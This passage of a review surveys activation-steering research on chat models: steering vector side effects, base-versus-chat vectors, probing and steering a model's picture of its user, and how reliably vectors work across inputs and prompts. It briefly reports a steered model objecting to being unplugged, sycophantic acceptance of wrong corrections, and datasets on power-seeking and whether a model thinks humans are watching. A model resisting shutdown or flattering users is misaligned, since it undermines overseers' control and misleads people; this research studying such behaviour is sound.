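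Steering can also have an effect that doesn't show in the reply. Pres and colleagues steered the model towards myopia and had it complete a sentence about getting a new car now or a better one in a year. The model chose to wait, but the word "immediate", which was not among the ten most likely next words without steering, now had a probability of 0.39. This was the same as the probability of "latter", so another run could have chosen the new car now.

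Fine-tuning on the same multiple-choice questions also tests how well training on answer letters carries over to free text. Panickssery and colleagues emphasise sycophancy, where fine-tuning to promote the behaviour reduced the free-text rating to 0.00 while the vector raised it to 1.26. But the fine-tuned model chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of held-out multiple-choice questions, so the training had failed even in that format and the result can't show whether it transfers to text. For five of the other six behaviours, fine-tuning raised the free-text rating more than the vector did. For corrigibility, for example, the rating was 6.49 with fine-tuning and 4.70 with the vector.

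### Side effects

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether steering vectors harm a model's general abilities, using ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem solving. They reduced every question to two options and measured the average probability the model assigned to the correct one. Without steering, the 13B model scored 0.63. Adding a vector usually left the score within 0.02 of that, although the refusal vector lowered it to 0.59. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.58, and subtracting the hallucination vector to 0.57.

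The paper calls the effect on capabilities minimal, which is fair for most of the additions. But random guessing between two options would score 0.50, so the unsteered model scored only 0.13 above chance. Subtracting the hallucination vector removed nearly half of that margin. A developer would want to subtract the hallucination and sycophancy vectors rather than add them.

Subtracting the sycophancy vector had a mildly helpful side effect. It raised the 13B model's score on TruthfulQA from 0.60 to 0.62, while adding the vector lowered the score to 0.57. Panickssery and colleagues call the effect small and say it needs more study. Pres and colleagues found that adding the vector had almost no effect on the 7B model's preference between truthful and made-up statements.

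Later tests showed larger losses in abilities that multiple-choice questions don't measure well. Raj chose multipliers that kept estimated losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, within three percentage points. He then tested other tasks with the same settings. On average across his four models, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6%. The size of the mathematics loss is uncertain because the test had only 64 questions and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings. Perplexity rose more reliably with the strength of the added direction.

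### Vectors from the base model

Chat training might create directions for behaviours such as corrigibility, or it might reuse ones the base model already has. Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors from the Llama 2 7B base model and compared them with the chat model's vectors for the same behaviours, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Similarity generally fell in later layers, but it had a peak between layers 7 and 15. The base model's vectors also steered the chat model well, especially when added between layers 10 and 15.

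They conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback changed representations less in these layers than in others. The result also makes it unlikely that chat training created the directions from nothing. It's less clear whether the base model's behaviour depends on these directions, since the transfer test steered only the chat model.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) compared seven pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Xu computed a direction for explaining things by analogy from the difference between prompts that asked for an analogy and prompts that asked for a technical explanation. Every base model had such a direction, but adding it hardly affected the output of the Gemma base models, while the Qwen base models responded somewhat. The cosine similarity between base and chat directions was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen and 0.37 to 0.66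 for Gemma.

Xu attributes the difference to training data, because Qwen's developers mixed instructions and answers into the base model's training and Gemma's did not. This explanation is plausible, but the three model families differ in many other ways. A base model that ignores the question would also get poor ratings even if the direction worked well. Xu partly addresses this by measuring how much steering changed the next-token probabilities. Steering also changed these far less in the Gemma base models than in their chat versions.

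Vectors from chat models can also steer base models. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) reports that they did so better than the base models' own vectors. The transfer was weaker in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), where vectors trained on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to improve mathematical reasoning gave the base version 28% of the gain that its own vectors gave. Together with the Llama 2 result, these findings suggest that chat training often makes existing directions more effective, and that how much it changes them depends on the model.

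### Does the model use the direction when left alone?

CAA is a manipulation experiment, so it leaves open whether the model relies on the direction when nobody adds anything.

Panickssery and colleagues have some evidence that activations vary along their vectors as expected even when no vector is added, though, as with a probe, this is only a correlation. In a reply to a request for help with hacking a friend's Instagram account, the activations at the tokens of "I cannot help" pointed along the refusal vector, and those at the tokens describing the hacking pointed against it.

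Subtracting the vector pushes the activations the opposite way but does not test whether the model needs the direction. In the two-number example, subtracting $v = (0, 2)$ from the activations (1, 1) and (1, 3) gives (1, −1) and (1, 1). The two replies still differ along $v$ by as much as before, so later layers can still tell them apart. Removing the direction, as in the termination test, would turn both into (1, 0). Panickssery and colleagues did not test removal.

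Adding a direction can also change behaviour by activating a part of the model that is normally inactive. Suppose a later unit computes $\max(0, x_2 - 4)$, where $x_2$ is the second number in the activation, and its output makes the reply more compliant. In ordinary use $x_2$ never exceeds 3, so the unit always outputs zero. Adding $2v$ to (1, 1) raises $x_2$ to 5 and switches the unit on. The vector would reliably change behaviour even though the unit had never influenced an ordinary reply. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls directions dormant if they have almost no effect at their natural values but a strong effect at other values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds that an unnatural activation can seem harmless in one context and change behaviour in another, so researchers should report how far their interventions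 move activations from normal ones.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under realistic assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering does. Prompts form a countable set, while activations lie in a continuous space, so a steered activation will almost surely miss every point that a prompt can reach. The theorem covers only exact matches, so it would hold even for a shift too small to change a single word of the output. Their experiments give a better sense of the distance. They searched on three models for prompts that would reproduce the steered activations, and even the closest prompts they found produced activations far from the steered ones.

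Panickssery and colleagues suggest that if CAA easily triggers an unwanted behaviour, the behaviour may also occur in deployment. Mishra and colleagues reply that producing a behaviour by changing the activations doesn't show that a user could produce it with a prompt. Steering can therefore suggest behaviours to look for, but someone still has to find prompts that produce them.

Changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector does not establish what the vector represents. Turner warns that a "corrigibility vector" need not produce the kind of corrigibility the researchers intended, and Raj notes that a direction with a specific effect need not be the model's only mechanism for the behaviour. Labels can also be unreliable. In an example from Panickssery and colleagues, the model accepts being unplugged when the survival instinct vector is added and objects when it is subtracted, the reverse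 of what the name suggests.

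## How Llama 2 Chat represents its user

A chat model may answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024; not the group behind SelfIE) looked for a "user model" in Llama 2 13B Chat, meaning internal information about the user that affects the replies. They trained probes to read four user attributes, steered the model with directions from those probes, and built a dashboard that showed people the readings while they chatted.

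### Reading four attributes

Training such a probe takes conversations with users whose attributes the researcher knows. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat play users with an assigned age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status, which gave them 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute. They then trained two linear probes for each attribute:

- The reading probe uses a conversation with an extra sentence at the end, such as "I think the age of this user is", and reads the activation where the model is about to name the attribute.
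- The control probe reads the activation at the last token of the user's message, with nothing added.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later checked how much of the probes' accuracy the text alone could explain. He trained a classifier on the same conversations using only counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences.

| Attribute | Groups | Reading probe | Control probe | Text counts only |
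|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 2 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Education | 3 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The reading probe is two or three points more accurate than the control probe on every attribute, but neither clearly beats counting words. Garg suggests expressing a probe's score as a share of the possible improvement over such a baseline:

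$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

With a ceiling of 1, the reading probes' shares are 0.11 for age and −0.24 for education. The baselines are only 0.02 to 0.08 below that ceiling, so a difference of one point can change the shares a lot, and the raw scores are a better guide here.

The classifier did about as well when it saw only the user's side of the conversation, so the clues are in what the role-played users wrote. Some of these clues come from the style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2 Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. He concludes that the published accuracies don't show whether Llama 2 Chat has a user model. A probe could score well by detecting telling words, which Llama 2 Chat has to encode whether or not it has a user model.

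### Changing the user's attributes

Steering provides evidence that word counts can't provide. Chen and colleagues had the model answer 30 questions per attribute with a probe's direction added to its activations. GPT-4 judged whether the steering had worked by choosing between two answers. For gender, steering succeeded 93% of the time with the control probe's direction and 80% with the reading probe's, although the reading probe was the better classifier.

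This is the study's most interesting result, but it is weak evidence by itself. The difference between 28 and 24 successes on 30 questions could be due to chance. Guessing would score 50%, so 24 successes (80%) is less impressive than it sounds. A forced choice also counts a trivial difference between two answers the same as a serious one.

In one example of a potentially serious difference, Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, and the model told a user asking about travel that no direct flights existed. Suggesting a cheaper route could help someone with little money, but whether a direct flight exists doesn't depend on the traveller's income. A user who got this answer couldn't know that a different status could have changed it. Because Chen and colleagues set the status themselves, the example doesn't show that the model gives this answer to people who are actually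 poor.

The forum post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* reports a larger test on the same model, using questions with checkable answers. In 1,000 school math problems, the model had answered correctly and the user insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason. In a follow-up pilot, the model had been wrong and the user was right.

| Steering | Accepts a wrong correction | Accepts a right correction |
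|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |

A random vector of the same size changed almost nothing. Without steering, the model was 24 points more likely to accept a right correction than a wrong one. Steering towards "uneducated" left this gap at 25 points, so the model accepted fewer corrections but was no better at separating right ones from wrong ones. Steering towards "educated" nearly removed the gap. Deferring to an expert can be sensible, as a commenter on the post argued, but these users offered no argument for their corrections. The model's concessions were also shortest in the condition where it conceded most often.

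It's less certain that the direction represents education. It might also encode how confident or authoritative the user sounds, and comparing it with a random vector doesn't rule that out. Steering with the directions for age or socioeconomic status would have been a stricter test.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

Chen and colleagues suggest that the reading probe steers worse because its direction comes from a context with an added sentence about the user, which the ordinary chats they steered did not have. This is plausible, but one direction can read better and steer worse than another even when both come from the same activations. In the utility experiments on this model, logistic regression gave the most accurate direction, but steering with it had little effect on the writing.

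A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose activations have two numbers. The first is higher for older users and for long messages, and the second is higher only for long messages:

| User and message | Activation | First minus second |
|---|---|---|
| Young, short | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Young, long | (3, 3) | 0 |
| Old, short | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Old, long | (5, 3) | 2 |

The first number alone doesn't reliably indicate age, since it is 3 for a young user's long message and 2 for an old user's short one. Subtracting the second number corrects for length and separates the ages perfectly, so the best probe points along (1, −1). But the difference between the average old and average young activation is (2, 0). Adding that difference to the activation of a young user's short message gives (2, 0), which is the activation of an old user's short message. Adding the probe direction instead gives (1,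 −1). The probe scores this as 2, "old", but no old user's message produces this activation, and later layers may process it quite differently from one that does come from an old user.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

$\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the group averages, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for variation within the groups, as the probe in the example does, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference that CAA uses. They compared steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount, so that a direction wouldn't appear more effective just because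 it disturbed the model more.

Sadeghi and Becker tested the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment in chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. This is much better evidence for a gap between probing and steering than the four questions about gender. Still, the mean difference may not always be the best choice for steering. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56% stronger effect, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering used matched texts. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula, and they caution that their results don't directly cover trained probes like those of Chen and colleagues.

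*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted trained probes to directions that have a large effect on later computation. This improved steering substantially, often making it as effective as steering with the mean difference. The probes' median accuracy at detecting the concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what made the original probes poor at steering therefore contributed little to their accuracy.

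The gap can also appear when the model does use the direction. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), activations carried information about failures in medical reasoning, but 29 steering configurations did not correct them. Erasing the direction that carried this information lowered performance by 3.6 points, which suggests that the model was using it. The paper proposes that the direction is entangled with the computation needed for the task, so steering along it disturbs that computation.

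### What people did with the dashboard

The dashboard, called TalkTuner, sat beside a chat window. It showed the probes' readings, which shifted as people typed, and let users change them to steer the replies. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), even "Hi, how are you?" might move the age reading from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might move it to older adult.

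Nineteen people tried the display. After six turns of conversation, its readings were right 78% of the time, well below the 94 to 98% that the reading probes reached on role-played users. The readings were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Both figures are lower than 78%, presumably because they include earlier turns. With so few participants, a few unusual conversations could account for much of the difference, but lower accuracy for women would be a serious flaw in a tool meant to expose bias.

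Chen and colleagues report that participants liked seeing the internal state, and that it helped them expose biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control. The evidence on trust consists of comments from 19 participants, which can't establish whether the dashboard raises or lowers trust on average. Noticing bias could reduce users' trust in the chatbot even if being able to control it increased their trust.

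In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) ran a controlled online study of a related display. Participants wrote a system message for an emotional-support chatbot based on Llama 3.2 3B. The interface projected the activation at the message's last token onto directions for traits such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity, and showed the predicted personality as a chart. Compared with a plain chatbot interface, the chart significantly increased trust but didn't change how people revised their designs.

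It is worrying that people trusted the chatbot more without using the information to change it, because that trust is justified only if the readings are accurate. Karny and colleagues also found that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits when compared with the model's internal trait scores. Where a score poorly predicts how the chatbot behaves, the error may have been in the chart rather than in the participant's judgment.

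### User models in newer chat models

Later work suggests that the biggest weakness of the original probes is their reliance on role-played users. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used the same "I think the … of this user is" sentence on newer models, with users who stated their demographic group or hinted at it through stereotypes. The probes reached 100% accuracy in every model. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a frontier model, to infer users' demographics from real conversations. Gender and English proficiency were the only attributes for which Kimi did better than always guessing the largest group.

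Real people may reveal little about themselves, so a probe could do badly on their conversations even if the model represents its user. A model can also represent its user wrongly, and a probe for the user's real attributes would miss that representation.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, therefore used the model's own guesses as the target. They asked chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo-3 7B multiple-choice questions about the users in about 58,000 texts, including about 27,000 real conversations. In Llama 3.1, probes trained on explicit introductions scored 0.99 on similar introductions (measured by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights every group equally), but only 0.43 at recovering the model's guesses from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on that second task.

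They also trained a representation for reading and steering together. One matrix, $A$, compresses the activation $h$ from a conversation into 128 numbers, and another, $B$, adds them to the activation $h'$ of a copy of the model that sees only the question:

$$v = A\,h, \qquad h'_{\text{new}} = h' + B\,v$$

Training adjusts both matrices until the copy gives the same guesses about the user as the original. In Llama 3.1, this representation was almost as readable as the full activation but much better for steering. Steering with it changed 78% of the model's answers about the user to the chosen value, compared with 21% for mean differences computed on the full activations and 13% for random vectors.

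Again, readability was similar but steering was very different. Part of the matrices' advantage comes from the study's design, because Holmov and colleagues trained them to change answers to questions about the user, then measured success with such questions. The steering also wasn't very precise, since it changed 37% of answers about attributes it was supposed to leave alone. More important for users, changing the represented intent also changed whether the models refused a harmful request, even though the request stayed the same.

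None of these steering experiments shows that a chat model uses its representation of the user in ordinary conversations. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) came closer by removing a direction in the activations as well as measuring it. The study compared pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, each ending with a request for five films. In five newer chat models, hints that the user was Black or a child reliably changed the recommendations. For these hints, the recommendations tended to change more when the two conversations' activations differed more.

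Removing the average direction of that difference could suppress the effect, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. This is the termination test that the study of Llama 2 Chat lacked. But the direction contains everything the hints changed, and a mention of Kwanzaa could lead to films about Black families because of the topic, even if the model doesn't represent the user as Black. Also, removing one attribute's influence while leaving another's intact worked only for some models and attributes.

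## How steady steering results are across inputs, prompts and models

Most of the steering results so far are averages over many questions, but an average can rise even if the vector pushes many individual answers the wrong way. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues therefore measured the effect of contrastive activation addition (CAA) on each input separately.

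### Steerability, one input at a time

For each multiple-choice question $x$, they took the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They recorded this difference, $m_c(x)$, at seven steering multipliers $c$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the seven points. The slope of that line is the steerability. Since the multipliers are symmetric around zero, it comes to

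$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c c\, m_c(x)}{\sum_c c^2} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_c c\, m_c(x)$$

With a slope of 2, each unit increase in the steering multiplier adds 2 to the logit difference. If the two answers were equally likely before steering, a multiplier of 1 would raise the probability of the matching answer from 50% to 88%. A negative slope means steering towards the behaviour makes the matching answer less likely.

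A dataset's steerability is the average of the slopes for its questions. Suppose the slope is +2 on 60% of the questions and −1 on the other 40%. The average is $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.8$, a moderate success on average, even though a multiplier of 1 would lower the probability of the matching answer from 50% to 27% on the questions with a negative slope.

Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most of the datasets contain about 1,000 questions written by a language model, on subjects such as political views, personality traits and willingness to seek power. The researchers computed each steering vector from 40% of a dataset, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 50%.

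Slopes varied widely in every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of them were negative. The vector for accepting a neutral change of goals worked well, with most slopes close to a high median. For the preference for immediate rewards (myopia), the slopes formed two separate clusters. Large effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out, which may explain why adding the myopia vector to the 7B model barely changed its average multiple-choice score in the original CAA experiments.

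A reversal rate near 50% can mean that the vector had no consistent effect, since a vector unrelated to the behaviour would also move about half the answers the wrong way. The rate also treats a slope of −0.01 the same as a slope of −2. Where the slopes cluster around zero, it is more accurate to say that the vector failed than that it steered backwards. Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the datasets where steering worked worst and found the same layer for almost all of them, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the poor results.

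### The position and wording of the answer

Part of the variation between inputs came from the format of the questions. In some datasets, the vector worked much better when the matching answer was B than when it was A, and in others the reverse was true. When the options were "Yes" and "No", models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes". These two features explained much of the variation in several datasets, even though Tan and colleagues had made A and B the matching answer equally often, and likewise "Yes" and "No".

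A small calculation shows how strong such a bias can be. Suppose the slope is +2 whenever the matching answer is B and −1 whenever it is A. We can split this into an effect $b$ of the behaviour and an effect $l$ of the letter:

$$b + l = 2, \qquad b - l = -1, \qquad \text{so } b = 0.5 \text{ and } l = 1.5$$

The vector pushes the model towards B three times as hard as towards the behaviour. In a balanced test set, the letter effect cancels out and the average slope is 0.5, so the dataset's score would not show the preference for B.

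Balancing the data cancels any letter difference that is the same in every question, but the resulting vector may still make later layers favour one letter. Correcting for the model's general preference for a letter doesn't help either, because subtracting a constant from the logit of B moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

If a "myopia" vector works mainly when the myopic answer is "Yes", its name describes the dataset better than it describes what the vector does in the model, which is a problem for using steering as an explanation. Answer format explains only part of the variation, though, and in many datasets much of it remained unexplained.

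### When the prompt changes

Users and developers write all sorts of instructions, so a useful vector has to work with prompts other than the ones it came from. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For example, with a dataset that measures whether the model believes no human is watching it, they computed a vector using an ordinary system message and applied it when the user's message began "You believe you are being watched by humans." In a harder version, the system message used to compute the vector and the user's message in the test contained opposite instructions.

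Datasets that steered well under the original prompt mostly steered well under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.694 for Qwen. However, rank correlation does not measure the size of the effects, and steerability was lower on average after the change, particularly in Qwen. Some vectors lost much of their effect under a reasonable change of prompt.

Vectors tended to carry over better between two prompts if the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. Tan and colleagues see this as a problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. The relationship was weak, with a correlation between the gap in behaviour between the prompts and relative steerability of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen, so I would treat it only as a warning.

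All of these tests also kept the multiple-choice format. In the original CAA experiments, some vectors that worked in that format had no effect on free text.

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) instead varied the prompts used to compute the vectors and kept the test prompt the same. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. Their seven types of prompt used different combinations of a prefilled answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples.

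Steering worked in the right direction on average with every type of prompt, and no type was clearly best. With each type, steering moved 29 to 43% of the test questions the wrong way. On the six datasets where steering worked best, 9.5 to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way, and on the six worst, about half did.

The vectors were often quite different. For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between vectors from different types of prompt ranged from 0.07, almost perpendicular, to 0.86. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that different types of prompt mostly succeeded on the same datasets but often helped different questions within a dataset. The vectors from five worked examples tended to help the questions that several of the other vectors hurt. If all seven vectors approximated one internal "myopia" direction, they should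 mostly have helped the same questions.

### Why some behaviours steer better than others

CAA averages the difference vectors for individual training questions. Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger average effects and fewer reversals on datasets where these vectors pointed in similar directions.

The thesis shows the disagreement in another way, by dividing the typical length of the individual differences by the length of their average. If all the differences point the same way, this ratio is 1. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel, so the average is shorter and the ratio is higher. The ratio was near 2 for the datasets that steered best and above 4 for those that steered worst. When the differences all have about the same length, the ratio is one divided by their average cosine similarity to the steering vector:

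$$\frac{\lVert d_i \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert} \approx \frac{1}{\text{average } \cos(d_i, v)}$$

Even in the best datasets, the average cosine between a difference and the vector that replaced it was only about 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the earlier two-number example, the differences (6, 1) and (−6, 3) averaged to (0, 2), which gives a ratio of about 3.2. Yet the behaviour in that example lies along a single direction, and all the disagreement in direction comes from the answer letter. A high ratio therefore doesn't prove that a behaviour lacks a direction of its own.

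Closer agreement between the individual differences does not guarantee better steering. Adding an instruction to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely. When these prompts had no filled-in answer, ten pairs were usually enough to get nearly the same vector as the full data. Yet these vectors steered no better than the others, possibly because every positive prompt then contained the same kind of instruction, so the differences had the instruction in common as well as the behaviour.

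The second predictor is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two group averages and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the two groups along the line and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. In the datasets that steered well, the groups hardly overlapped. In those that steered badly, they overlapped a lot. Along directions found by trained classifiers, the thesis reports little overlap even for datasets that steered badly. But it measured separation on the same 1,000 activations that it used to fit those classifiers, so this result may just be overfitting.

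These predictors may be linked to the size of the steering effect partly through vector length. Braun and colleagues added each vector at its natural length, and disagreement among the differences makes a vector shorter, so datasets with poor agreement got a weaker push. Rescaling all the vectors to one length, as the original CAA experiments did, would show how much of the link remains. A weaker push doesn't so easily explain why more answers moved in the wrong direction, so that part of the finding is more persuasive.

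The thesis concludes that CAA fails when a straight-line approximation is too simple for the behaviour. Adding one vector everywhere can work only if every input needs roughly the same change. Suppose that agreeing with the user means moving along (1, 2) for political questions and along (1, −2) for factual ones. The average is (1, 0), which is a poor match for both. The lengths of the individual difference vectors varied by similar relative amounts in all the datasets, which suggests that the failures come from inconsistent direction rather than inconsistent length.

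This account is plausible, but the thesis acknowledges that the evidence for it is correlational. It would be more convincing if a more flexible method, such as one that chooses a different shift for each input, succeeded on the datasets where CAA failed. The thesis leaves that test to future work. Tan and colleagues mention other possible explanations, including low-quality datasets and labels that combine several behaviours the model treats separately.

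### The three sizes of Llama 2 Chat

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied CAA to the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models, testing only their refusal of harmful requests. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers in all three models. Tan and colleagues' layer search gave a similar result for the 70B model, where layer 30 of 80 worked best. Subtracting the vector had a larger effect than adding it, perhaps because safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal.

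Ali and colleagues also report that steering becomes less effective as models grow, and fit a curve to the peak effect $y$ for a model with $x$ billion parameters:

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

The curve has three adjustable numbers and is fitted to three models, so a close fit is not evidence that its shape is right. It gives peak effects of about 0.21 for 7B, 0.09 for 13B and 0.08 for 70B. Nearly all of the decline is between 7B and 13B, even though 70B is about five times the size of 13B.

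The original CAA results also show a smaller effect on this behaviour in the 13B model than in the 7B model. But for myopia, adding the vector worked on multiple-choice questions in the 13B model and not in the 7B model. Establishing a general effect of model size would require testing many more behaviours and matching steering strength fairly across models, because a vector of a given length is a smaller relative change when a model's activations are longer. Raj handles this by dividing the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations at that layer.

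### What carries over to newer models

The ranking of behaviours by steerability is fairly similar from one model to another. Across Tan and colleagues' datasets, the rank correlation between Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat was 0.769, and it was 0.586 after the prompt changes. They also found high correlations when they added Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B to the comparison. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. That could mean different models represent the same behaviours in similar ways, or just that some datasets have clearer questions.

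*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested 38 multiple-choice datasets on six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and found the same two predictors of steerability. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models. Agreement among the individual differences did almost as well, at 0.63 to 0.82.

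To study why, they built artificial activations from a known feature direction plus interfering features. In this data, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly with how close the computed vector was to the true direction (rank correlation 0.91), and only weakly with the number of interfering features. This supports the idea that steering fails when CAA recovers the wrong direction, although building the data this way assumes that a true direction exists. The ratio also rises with the vector's length, so it may share the mechanical link described above.

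Even real separation in the activations may not be enough for steering to work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a 2026 study of four model architectures, found that some concepts were present in the activations of Gemma and OLMo, but steering could affect them only in late layers.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* argues that a direction steers well only where it lines up with the output vectors that determine the next token.

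Average effects also repeat on new questions. Raj chose a layer and strength for each behaviour using one set of questions and tested them on another. The gains on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945. This is consistent with the reversals on individual inputs, since a vector can help the same share of questions each time and hurt the rest.

Raj's results were less steady once he also required steering to preserve other abilities. When the allowed loss on three benchmarks was one percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both the behaviour test and the ability test on new questions, compared with 72.7% when the allowed loss was three points. With 1,200 to 1,500 questions per benchmark, a harmless vector could fail the one-point test by chance.

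*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) reports that the general pattern across layers and strengths also held for CAA on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, and that the larger model was more robust to the added vectors. However, the strength needed can vary widely between models. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* that vectors from linear probes needed strengths more than 20 times smaller in Llama 3.2 3B than in two other small models.

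Fan and colleagues tested steering on free text, with 150 concepts, 50 prompts and 1.4 million steered replies. They counted a reply as a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt. Depending on the model and method, 11 to 23% of replies succeeded. These rates include replies steered far too weakly or too strongly, so a user who tuned the strength would do better. Success rose with strength at first, then fell as the replies became incoherent. A single slope can't describe such a curve, so steerability measured at small multipliers is a poor guide to the effects of stronger steering.

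The best steering strength varied a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. But a classifier could often predict the outcome from the first few tokens by comparing the hidden states with and without steering. For vectors computed as mean differences, its macro F1 was about 0.72 on concepts outside its training data.

It is less clear that separation predicts success in free text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found a correlation of −0.045 between separation and the average rating of the steered replies. However, their measure of separation ignored the spread within each group. They also used the final rating rather than the change that steering caused, so a behaviour the model already showed could score well even with a vector that had no effect. The result doesn't refute the predictors,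 but it is a reason to test them on free text.

Bas and Novak also found that the success of steering varied widely with the kind of behaviour. For personality traits, steering matched or slightly beat prompting, with an average rating of 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 51.4 against 89.1 for prompting. They suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't easily supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person.

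In the broadest comparison of models, *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods other than CAA on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One of these methods, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last. On one TruthfulQA measure, it raised the score of the original Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.52, but that of Llama 2 7B only from 0.43 to 0.44. Of the other eight models they tried it on, only Pythia clearly improved. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers, but in the models they examined, the right and wrong answers tended to become probable at the same layer.

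The other two methods try to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. Given pairs such as "France, Paris", a model can work out that it should name capitals. A function vector adds up the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and the researcher adds it to the activations for a prompt without examples. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation in the new prompt. Da Silva and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy with five examples each method recovered, over 11 tasks:

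| Accuracy recovered | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, tuned | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| All of it | 12% | 28% | 16% |

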